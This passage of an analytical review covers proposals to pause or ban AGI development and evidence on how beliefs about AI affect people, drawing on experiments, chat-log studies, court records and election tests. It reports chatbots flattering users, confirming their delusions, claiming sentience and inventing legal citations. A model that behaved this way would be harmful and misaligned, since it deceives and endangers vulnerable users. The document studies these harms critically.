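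Nobody knows how much narrow AI tools can do. AlphaFold shows that a system built for one purpose can change a scientific field. But the mathematical results of 2026 came largely from general language models, and a researcher looking for a cure may not know in advance which narrow tool to build.

Aguirre's line may also be hard to enforce. Developers can often make a general model more autonomous by adding software that lets it plan, use other programs and check its own work. The system that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux was already working on its own. A regulator would therefore have to watch how people run models as well as how they train them, which is one reason to cap the computing used for both.

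Aguirre and Gebru would both prefer tools to AGI, but they mean different things by "tool." Aguirre could count a general assistant under close human supervision as a tool, because he worries mainly about losing control. Gebru and Torres would object to it however well people controlled it, because it would have no stated purpose.

### Calls for a pause or a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Bostrom, they want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They expect AGI research to succeed, and they think success would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

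Gebru also wants this research to stop, but for nearly opposite reasons, and new evidence affects the two positions differently. When an AI system proves a famous theorem, Yudkowsky and Soares have more reason to be afraid, while Gebru's claim that the industry is selling faulty goods becomes harder to defend. Ten years of stalled progress would have the opposite effect. Some doubts about success don't involve hostile machines. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions whether general intelligence helps a species survive, given that horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years without it.

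The AI Futures Project has a more detailed proposal, called Plan A. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, stop development in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. Each would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and visit data centres.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan finds a weakness in long pauses of this kind. Both countries keep acquiring computers, so the later a country starts cheating, the faster it can advance. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level. Two years later it would need less than six months, which leaves the other side less time to notice and respond. Each country then has to pay for closer monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

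In Gan's main example, that happens after about 19 months. The agreement lasts about 25 months if both sides also carry out safety research that the other can verify, and about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. All of these are well short of Plan A's five years. The figures depend on guesses about what each country would gain, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the number of months. The agreement runs out only because the number of computers keeps growing, so a cap on computing power like Aguirre's would address the cause.

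Bostrom lists other ways for a pause to go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work could move to less careful countries or to the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends. Enforcing the pause might require so much surveillance that governments become more authoritarian. These are reasons to design and time a pause carefully, and some apply to any attempt at regulation. Bostrom accepts that even a failed campaign for a pause could bring more money to safety research.

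People who favour a pause often argue that society can reverse a delay but not an extinction. Bostrom replies that the deaths that occur during a delay are also irreversible. Both points are true, and whether to pause depends on how likely extinction is, how much of AGI's benefits safer tools could provide, and whether people alive today owe anything to people who do not yet exist.

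## Experiments on how beliefs about AI change what people do

The claim that believing AGI has been reached does harm is easier to test than the claim that a pause would prevent a catastrophe, which nobody can test in advance. This is because researchers can change what people believe about a system without changing the system. They randomly assign people to read different descriptions of it, and if the groups then behave differently, the descriptions are very probably the cause. Gebru and Mitchell need this kind of evidence to support their argument.

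Many of these studies report their results as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

### Help from an AI that did not exist

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) used a placebo, like the sugar pill in a drug trial, to test how much of an AI's benefit comes from expecting it to work. They told people that an AI would read their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam and choose word puzzles of a suitable difficulty. But there was no AI, and the puzzles came in random order.

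In the clearer of the two experiments, 75 people each tried 40 puzzles with supposed AI help and 40 without. They expected to solve 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without it (*d* = 0.32), but they solved almost the same share, 61.2% and 60.8% (*d* = 0.02). Afterwards they still thought they had done better with the AI. In the other experiment, which had 255 participants, an AI that supposedly responded to mistakes raised expectations. The webcam AI did not reliably raise them, and neither AI changed how many puzzles people solved.

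Out of 40 puzzles, 61.2% is 24.5 and 60.8% is 24.3. On average, people therefore predicted their scores almost perfectly when they believed the AI was helping them, and underestimated their scores by three puzzles when they expected no help. The false belief happened to correct their lack of confidence.

Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tried the method on the computer mouse, a product that companies advertise as "AI-assisted". In three rounds, 28 students used the same ordinary mouse. Before one round they heard that AI would steady the cursor, and before another that it would also respond to their pulse and sweat. They expected to do better with AI, but their speed, accuracy and ratings of the mouse stayed the same. With so few students, the study could detect only medium or large effects. Such expectations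 are also hard to lower. Participants in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) expected a sham AI to help them even after reading a negative description of it.

However, a sham AI gives no advice that people could mistakenly follow, so researchers studying over-reliance need a system that does.

### One chatbot, several descriptions

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 310 people to try a chatbot that gave mental health advice. They told some people that it cared about them, some that it was manipulative, and the rest that it had no motives. About half the participants talked to GPT-3 and the others to ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows handwritten rules. People trusted GPT-3 much more if they had been told that it cared. Trust in ELIZA averaged about 2 on a seven-point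 scale whatever people had been told. People may believe such descriptions only when the chatbot is fairly good, in which case hype could become more effective as chatbots improve.

According to MIT News, 88% of those who read the positive description believed it, but only 44% of those who read the negative one did.

Pataranutaporn told Scientific American about a feedback loop in which people who think an AI cares about them treat it more warmly, and it becomes warmer in return. The evidence for this loop is weaker than the evidence on trust, because when the researchers analysed the tone of the conversations, they grouped people by the motive they perceived in the chatbot, not the motive they had read about. Someone whose conversation went badly may have decided afterwards that the chatbot was manipulative, so the conversation could have caused the belief.

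Claims about an AI's ability matter more for AGI than claims about its motives. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. An introductory page described the model accurately, or as a stronger or weaker member of its family, so a person using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Everyone then used the model to create a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. People who read an inflated description thought the model was more intelligent before they used it, and this gap narrowed but did not close after the three tasks. The quality of participants' work depended on the model's real ability, not on the description.

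In the acronym task, people with an oversold model sent shorter and more frequent requests than people with an undersold one. They also submitted acronyms closer to the model's own wording, with a similarity of 0.32 against 0.17, where 1 means identical. This suggests greater reliance on the model, though some of the difference may come from using a worse one. Researchers can oversell a model only if a better one exists, so 36 of the 54 people in the oversold group used the weakest models and none used the strongest. The undersold group had the opposite imbalance. This makes the lasting gap in ratings more striking, because the people who thought more highly of their model had, on average, used a worse one.

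Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, looked at what people do when a model is wrong. In their first experiment, 470 people watched either a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. The companion video led people to credit the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. But these viewers trusted the models' output less than people who had watched the tool video (4.31 versus 4.77 on a seven-point scale).

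In the second experiment, 604 people answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious assistant whose answers came from GPT-4o. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The videos did not reliably change how often people agreed with Theta overall. But when Theta contradicted itself, viewers of the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants.

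| Study | People | System | Comparison | Beliefs and ratings | Behaviour and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | 75 | none | supposed AI help or no help | expected more correct answers (*d* = 0.32) | same share solved (*d* = 0.02) |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | 160 | GPT-3 | caring or manipulative | trust 5.13 or 3.81 out of 7 (*d* about 0.8) | no reliable difference in length of conversation |
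| Morabito and colleagues | 162 | six GPT and Claude models | oversold or undersold | intelligence 5.46 or 4.79 out of 7 before use (*d* = 0.66) | no difference in quality of work |
| Chen and colleagues | 470, then 604 | language models in general, then GPT-4o answers | companion video or other groups | mental capacities 2.76 or 2.40 out of 7 | agreement with Theta 74% to 77% in every group |

In all four studies, a few sentences or minutes were enough to change people's opinions, but their behavior and performance changed much less. The studies are good evidence that a description changes how people regard a system, but much weaker evidence that this change harms them.

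### Human-like wording, labels and bad advice

Critics blame the design of chatbots as well as the publicity. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research, gave 2,400 people in six countries different versions of GPT-4o and told them all that they were talking to an AI. The most human-like version had a name, wrote informally, varied its speed of reply and showed warmth. People rated it 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale and engaged with it more (*d* = 0.25). They could also entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot in a game with real rewards, and they entrusted no more to this version than to the plainest one (*d* = 0.002).

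Participants also found the human-like version no more intelligent, competent or conscious, so style alone may do little to spread belief in AGI. But such beliefs had little room to grow, because in an earlier round with 1,100 people in ten countries, 90% had called the chatbot at least somewhat intelligent and 75% had called it conscious. Human-like design seemed to raise trust in Brazil and lower it in Japan, though only about 100 people in each country tried each version. The conversations were about everyday matters such as food, and entrusting points to a chatbot is very different from accepting its advice about a medicine.

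A chatbot's warmth may influence people more when the chatbot is wrong. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) agreed with incorrect answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Warmth had no direct effect on how often they checked answers or on their overall accuracy. Only seven participants mentioned warmth, so most may not have noticed its influence.

Attributing a message to an expert rather than an AI made little difference to how well it persuaded people about politics or conspiracy theories. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policy moved their views by almost 10 points, regardless of whether the label named an AI or a human expert, although most people believed the label. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a similar result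 for GPT-4o, which could talk people out of conspiracy theories whether they thought it was an AI or an "expert". The source mattered more for health advice. In a survey experiment with 1,502 American adults, described in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, people believed human nurses more than AI, though how intuitive the advice seemed mattered most.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, provides the clearest evidence that high expectations of AI can do harm. Participants judged whether statements were true with advice from an AI. When the AI was poor and they didn't know it, they did worse than they would have alone, partly because they expected too much of it. Once they learned how poor it was, their accuracy recovered. A good AI helped them whether or not they knew how good it was. These results support publishing error rates for each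 task.

A general warning seems to have less effect than an error rate. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Labels that disclosed this tendency or its effects slightly reduced trust in the chatbot's performance (*d* = 0.11) and its morals (*d* = 0.16 to 0.18), but hardly changed the influence of its advice. A label stating only that it was an AI had no detectable effect. An error rate may work better because people can use it to judge how much to discount the advice, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

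### Warnings of extinction and concern about present harms

Gebru and others claim that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening lines from news stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

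Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. If warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, those who read the warnings should give these harms lower ratings than those who read nothing. The table shows the differences between these two groups. The earlier capability ratings come from the first experiment, and the earlier ratings of likelihood and impact come from the second.

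| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If none were true, three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 remain significant. So the warnings made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, and perhaps present harms as well.

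The only result that fits the distraction theory is the fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of present harms, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. That experiment's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any reduction these headlines cause in that rating is probably no more than 0.2 points out of ten. People in every group also thought present harms more likely than existential ones. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

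This is strong evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which reading about extinction makes an ordinary person care less about discrimination. We can infer little from it about money or regulation, because people can raise one rating without lowering another, which isn't true of spending from a fixed budget. Suppose a foundation spends $9 million of its $10 million AI budget on present harms and $1 million on extinction. After reading the headlines, its directors worry more about extinction and no less about discrimination, and they change the split to $7 million and $3 million. A survey would show no distraction, even though work on present harms had lost $2 million. Alarm could also attract new donors and increase both budgets, which the survey wouldn't detect either.

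Few participants are likely to have controlled a research budget or a regulator's agenda. They read five headlines once, while officials may hear the same warnings from company heads for years. By 2024 the control group, which read no headlines in the experiments, had probably seen many such warnings too, so the experiments measured the effect of reading a few more.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals that doesn't settle whether funding and regulatory attention are diverted. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes further and calls the distraction claim largely unsupported, because attention to present harms in policy and public debate has held steady or grown. But that attention might have grown more without the warnings, so the trend doesn't rule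 out distraction. To find out, researchers would have to track the decisions of funders and regulators.

### Telling people that a system is AGI

No participants in these experiments were told that a system was AGI or superintelligent, and there seems to be no published trial in which human participants were. The closest is *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025), which disclosed to simulated personas, not human players, that an AI opponent in the video game StarCraft II was superhuman. Trust among the expert personas rose from 1.70 to 4.35 out of 5, but this effect (*d* of about 4) was five times as large as the largest in the experiments on people described above.

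A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Everyone would use the same current AI assistant to answer 40 queries from a company's clients, after reading one of four introductions chosen at random:

1. Some researchers believe that systems like this one are already AGI, able to do most intellectual tasks that people can.
2. This is one of the most accurate assistants available.
3. Developers have tested this assistant on the following tasks, with the following error rates.
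4. This is the assistant you will be using.

The AGI introduction would be truthful, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have said much the same. The researchers could explain the opposing view afterwards. Comparing the AGI introduction with the second one would separate the effect of the idea of general intelligence from the effect of ordinary praise.

The researchers would choose two kinds of query on which they had already measured the assistant's natural error rate. Suppose it errs on 1% of calculations and on 20% of questions about what a client said weeks ago. Checking an answer costs the participant 5 cents and always reveals an error, and each uncaught error costs $1. Checking saves money on average when the error rate is above 5%, so the best plan is to check all 20 memory questions and none of the 20 calculations.

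If belief in AGI causes over-reliance, people who read the AGI introduction should check fewer memory questions than those who read the praise. Someone who switches from checking everything to checking nothing would lose an extra $3 on the memory questions but save 80 cents on the calculations, so the experiment measures the benefits of trust as well as the costs. It could also test whether belief in AGI leads people to shift blame to the machine, by asking participants who should pay for an error.

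If half the people who read the praise check a given memory question, the trial would need about 1,560 people in each group, or about 6,200 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%. Hoes and Gilardi recruited well over that total. Averaging each person's 20 decisions would reduce the number needed.

Many readers would not believe the AGI introduction. Comparing believers with everyone else would bias the result, because credulous people may check less anyway. Researchers should instead compare everyone given the introduction with everyone not given it, then divide the difference by the share of people whose belief it changed. If the introduction convinces an extra 20% of people and checking falls by two percentage points overall, checking falls by about ten points among the people it convinced, assuming it doesn't affect anyone else.

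### Time, stakes and justified trust

Nearly all of these experiments measured people within a single session. The MIT Media Lab summary of Pataranutaporn's study lists long-term effects as a subject for later work. Beliefs may weaken with use. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, viewers of the companion video who had already worked with Theta rated language models' cognitive abilities at 5.41 out of 7, compared with 5.83 for those who had not. But people outside a laboratory hear messages more than once. An employee may discover a chatbot's faults and later that day read that AGI has arrived, and no one knows which has more influence after a year.

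People are also more careful with AI advice when they are paid to be accurate. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped people from admitting they didn't know an answer. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people asked the AI less and answered more accurately, though they still rarely said "I don't know". PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* describes an experiment with 450 people in which a 20-cent bonus and instant feedback raised the rate at which they rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%. Because the bonus and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which one made people more careful. The difference matters outside the experiment because doctors and accountants have far more than 20 cents at stake,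 but seldom learn within seconds whether an answer was right.

It is also hard to tell whether participants trusted the systems too much. People accepted about 80% of Theta's wrong answers, but the researchers had made half of its answers wrong and chosen questions that few people could answer themselves. Someone whose usual assistant is right 95% of the time has good reason to trust a similar one, and eight questions without feedback give them little chance to learn that it is less reliable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Theta was probably less reliable than real systems. Experiments with planted errors show how people respond to an unusually bad assistant. To find out whether people trust their usual assistants too much, researchers would have to compare people's confidence in those assistants with how often the assistants are wrong.

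## What is observed when people use AI systems

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know both how much people trust an AI system and how often it is right. They rely on chat logs, medical notes, court decisions and tests of chatbots' answers. These sources cover much more serious outcomes than any experiment could, including deaths. But they provide weaker evidence of what caused those outcomes, because researchers did not randomly assign people to overestimate the AI system.

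### Delusions in long conversations

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations left someone confident of an outlandish belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) gives this count and mentions at least 14 deaths linked to such cases.

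*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, one of whom took their own life. Many of the 19 came from the same group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some users thought they had made discoveries in physics, such as faster-than-light travel, and some thought they had awakened a conscious being.

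All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, as Lemoine had treated LaMDA, and all discussed themes such as awakening, consciousness or superintelligence with it. In many of the logs, a key theme was the chatbot's sentience or the superintelligent abilities the user had supposedly unlocked. This is the closest researchers have come to observing harm from belief in AGI in ordinary use. From reading the logs, Moore and colleagues think that belief in a sentient chatbot led to other delusions, such as the idea that the user and chatbot were making scientific breakthroughs together.

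But people joined the study because they had been harmed, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. The sample therefore can't show how often people who see a mind in a chatbot are harmed. Belief that a chatbot has a mind is common. Most participants in one round of the Google Research experiments called the chatbot conscious. If that belief were enough to cause a delusional episode, such episodes would be common too.

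### Belief, flattery and illness

The chatbots encouraged these users. According to Moore and colleagues, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered users or told them what they wanted to hear. In 37.5% of messages the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in about 21% it presented itself as sentient. One person began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. The flattery thus partly produced the belief that the chatbot had a mind, which makes the two hard to separate. A Gemini model labelled the messages and agreed with human judges 78% of the time, so the percentages are approximate.

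Chandra and colleagues show mathematically that flattery alone can mislead even a perfectly rational user. In an invented example, a user gives even odds to having made a real discovery. The chatbot has ten relevant facts. Four favour the discovery and should each double the odds, while six count against it and should each halve them. All ten together would bring the odds to 1 to 4, a 20% chance. A flattering chatbot mentions only the four favourable facts, and a user who takes them for a fair sample arrives at 16 to 1, or 94%.

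Every statement in that conversation was true, which helps explain why Chandra and colleagues find that making a sycophantic chatbot stick to facts reduces delusional spirals but doesn't eliminate them. In the example, the user's only false belief about the chatbot is that it is impartial. He needn't think it is conscious, or even clever.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to examine how users and chatbots influenced each other. They compared a statistical model in which the chatbot only echoes the user's delusions with one in which its messages also affect what the user writes. The second model fitted the logs much better. Users' delusional messages had a stronger immediate effect, but the chatbot's effect on users faded more slowly and was larger after about two turns. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was larger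 in total than either effect, so once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it.

This is evidence about timing, and something the logs don't record could still explain the pattern. A man who stops sleeping during a manic episode may write increasingly strange messages, and a chatbot that only agreed with him could look like the cause. Mehta and colleagues say an experiment would settle the matter but would be unethical. They also counted delusions of every kind together, so their result can't isolate the effect of believing the chatbot has a mind.

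Some patients in the medical literature were already ill before a chatbot became involved. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started treatment. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose mania they attribute to drugs. His chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice, which is a serious harm even if it didn't cause the illness.

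People with psychosis have long built delusions out of the technology around them. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that earlier patients believed the radio and television carried messages meant for them. Unlike a radio, though, a chatbot answers, and the same commentary accepts that a fluent, responsive system makes it easier to perceive an intention behind the words. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's existing vulnerability combines with the chatbot's flattery and false statements. This seems the most plausible account so far, but it is a hypothesis and leaves open how much each part contributes.

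*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that reported cases of psychosis among chatbot users can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Psychosis is common enough that, with hundreds of millions of people using chatbots, many would become psychotic while using one even if chatbots had no effect on anybody. Case reports have sometimes been enough to identify the cause of a rarer condition. Doctors discovered the harm done by thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, partly because the limb defects it produced were otherwise so rare that a handful of cases stood out.

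### How common these conversations are

Larger samples help if researchers know who is in them. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how Danish psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients for words such as "chatbot". According to PsyPost, they found notes mentioning chatbots for 126 patients and judged that 38 of these patients may have been harmed, 11 of them through worsened delusions.

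Those 38 are 0.07% of all the patients but 30% of those whose notes mentioned a chatbot. Neither figure measures the risk to psychiatric patients who use chatbots, because nobody recorded how many did. Doctors are more likely to note that a patient uses a chatbot if it seems to be causing trouble, which makes 30% too high. Most doctors may never have asked, which makes 0.07% too low. The researchers say they have not shown a causal link. They also found patients who used chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

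OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seem unusually attached to the chatbot. The groups overlap. Platformer multiplied these shares by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

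These people have symptoms while using ChatGPT, but ChatGPT may not have caused the symptoms. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300, or 0.33%, nearly five times OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania together. A chatbot that had no effect on anyone's mind could therefore have just as many users with these symptoms.

Something so rare is also hard to count. Suppose that 70 users in 100,000 are psychotic, and that a program detects 63 of them but wrongly flags one healthy user in 1,000. It will also flag about 100 healthy people, so the apparent rate will be more than double the true one. OpenAI warns of this kind of error and expects its estimates to change.

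*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on the role of inflated belief. Researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one in 2,100 (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one.

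Claude did this mostly by validating what users already believed, and less often by inventing facts. Severe cases of users treating Claude as an authority, for instance by telling Claude it knew better than they did, were rarer than severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis. But among the worrying conversations, signs of actual harm were most strongly associated with treating Claude as an authority and with emotional attachment to it. This pattern would be expected if Gebru and Mitchell's argument were right, but also if people in desperate circumstances both defer to a chatbot and are easily misled. The study provides no way to distinguish between these explanations.

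Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average. A company that trains its models on such ratings may therefore teach them to flatter users.

| Source | People or conversations | Finding | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | 19 users who reported harm | all treated the chatbot as sentient | how many unharmed users did the same |
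| Aarhus University | nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | 38 apparently harmed | how many of the patients used chatbots |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's users in a week | 0.07% with possible psychosis or mania | how many would have had symptoms anyway |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million Claude conversations | signs of an adopted distortion in 0.048% | what happened to these users later |

Dependence raises the same problem of cause and effect. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, finds that emotional or social dependence on chatbots is associated with symptoms of mental illness. People may turn to a chatbot because they are lonely or depressed, feel worse because they have turned to it, or both. They can become dependent without overestimating the machine, since a person can know that a chatbot is software and still find it hard to stop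 talking to it.

### Invented cases in court

A judge can check whether a cited case exists, so courts can confirm this kind of error even when its cause is uncertain. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI made up, usually citations. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026 it held 1,398. The legal software vendor Vaquill (2026) counted 2,184 in October, 1,492 of them from the United States.

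The total tripled in less than ten months, but the pace hardly changed during 2026, with about five new cases a day before and after May. Of the 50 most recent entries in the May version, 28 concern people who represented themselves and 18 concern lawyers. The others include judges and an arbitrator.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT, took it for a kind of search engine. The court's opinion records that he thought the website "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". The court fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they stood by the cases after the judge had questioned them.

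Schwartz overrated ChatGPT's accuracy, which led directly to the harm. But his view of it was almost the opposite of a belief in AGI. He thought of it as a search engine, which finds documents and can't compose a judge's reasoning, and it did not occur to him that ChatGPT could. Someone who had thought of it as a clever but unreliable person might have checked its answers.

Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for lawyers' false citations after more than 2,000 published decisions. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 Alabama case, a partner at a large firm admitted adding citations from ChatGPT without checking them, although the firm had restricted such use. Haste explains this better than a false belief does. Similarly, the insurer in the earlier example skipped reviews because other people suffered the consequences of its errors. Lawyers' accounts of what they believed are also weak evidence,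 since the lawyers are trying to avoid punishment. According to Charlotin, one New York lawyer blamed the false citations on viruses and malware.

Tools built for legal research still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found rates of 17% to 33%. Three of the 18 recent entries about lawyers name such a tool, from LexisNexis or CoCounsel. These errors complicate Gebru's recommendation of systems with a stated task, since a lawyer has more reason to trust a product sold for legal work than a general chatbot. But Magesh and colleagues could measure an error rate because the task was clear, and a law firm can use that rate to decide how much to check.

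The damage can reach people who never used AI. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order over a prosecutor's citations and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

The list can't show how often AI misleads lawyers. If three times as many lawyers used AI and made mistakes at the same rate, the count would triple. It would also rise if judges began checking more citations. The list leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed, and Charlotin doesn't try to track false citations that people produced without AI, so there is nothing to compare the count with. The count does set a minimum, and it shows that publicity and fines have not stopped the practice.

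### Chatbots and voting rules

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, several groups checked what chatbots told people about voting. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the largest test, in which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good collected 151,872 answers from seven AI services. It took the wording of its questions from popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

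Accuracy depended more on the service than on the question. About one in three of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. When questions about voting were asked in Spanish, 32% got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Other tests produced higher figures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because an answer that gives the right deadline but omits the need for identification is incomplete without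 being wrong. According to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the task is hard because the rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. States United's *AI and Elections* also found incomplete and inconsistent answers, but says accuracy is improving.

All of these tests examined answers without tracking what voters did with them. Suppose that a million people each asked one question and that 5.9% of the answers were misleading. If everyone acted on the answer, 59,000 people would act on misleading information, but if nine in ten checked an official website first, only 5,900 would. Some of them would still have voted, and others might have got worse information from a neighbour. Without knowing what voters did, nobody can say how many people, if any, lost their vote because of the errors.

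The tests also didn't measure what voters believed about the chatbots. Someone who expected nine in ten answers to be correct would have been about right for ChatGPT in October but far too confident in Claude. People don't need to believe a chatbot has general intelligence to ask it for a polling date, and they got such answers from search engines for years. Believing that AGI has been reached might still make them check less, since a machine that can prove a new theorem seems unlikely to get a date wrong. This guess is plausible, but nobody has tested it on voters.

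### The harm of trusting too little

Harm from distrust of AI is much harder to find in records than harm from over-reliance. A court issues a decision about a lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist, but not about one whose client loses because the lawyer refused to use a tool that would have found the right case. Collections of incidents will therefore overstate how common over-reliance is relative to distrust.

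The best field evidence that people trust AI systems too little comes from decisions in which they can overrule a program's advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm recommended a decision based on its prediction of misconduct. When judges overrode it, 90% of them made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had chosen whom to override at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, so a rule against overriding would have made their decisions less accurate.

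A judge who mistakenly overrides the algorithm either jails someone who would have caused no trouble or frees someone who goes on to cause it. Either error is at least as serious as most of the harms in Charlotin's list. But the algorithm was a statistical tool for one task, and judges may distrust such a tool for reasons that don't apply to a chatbot.

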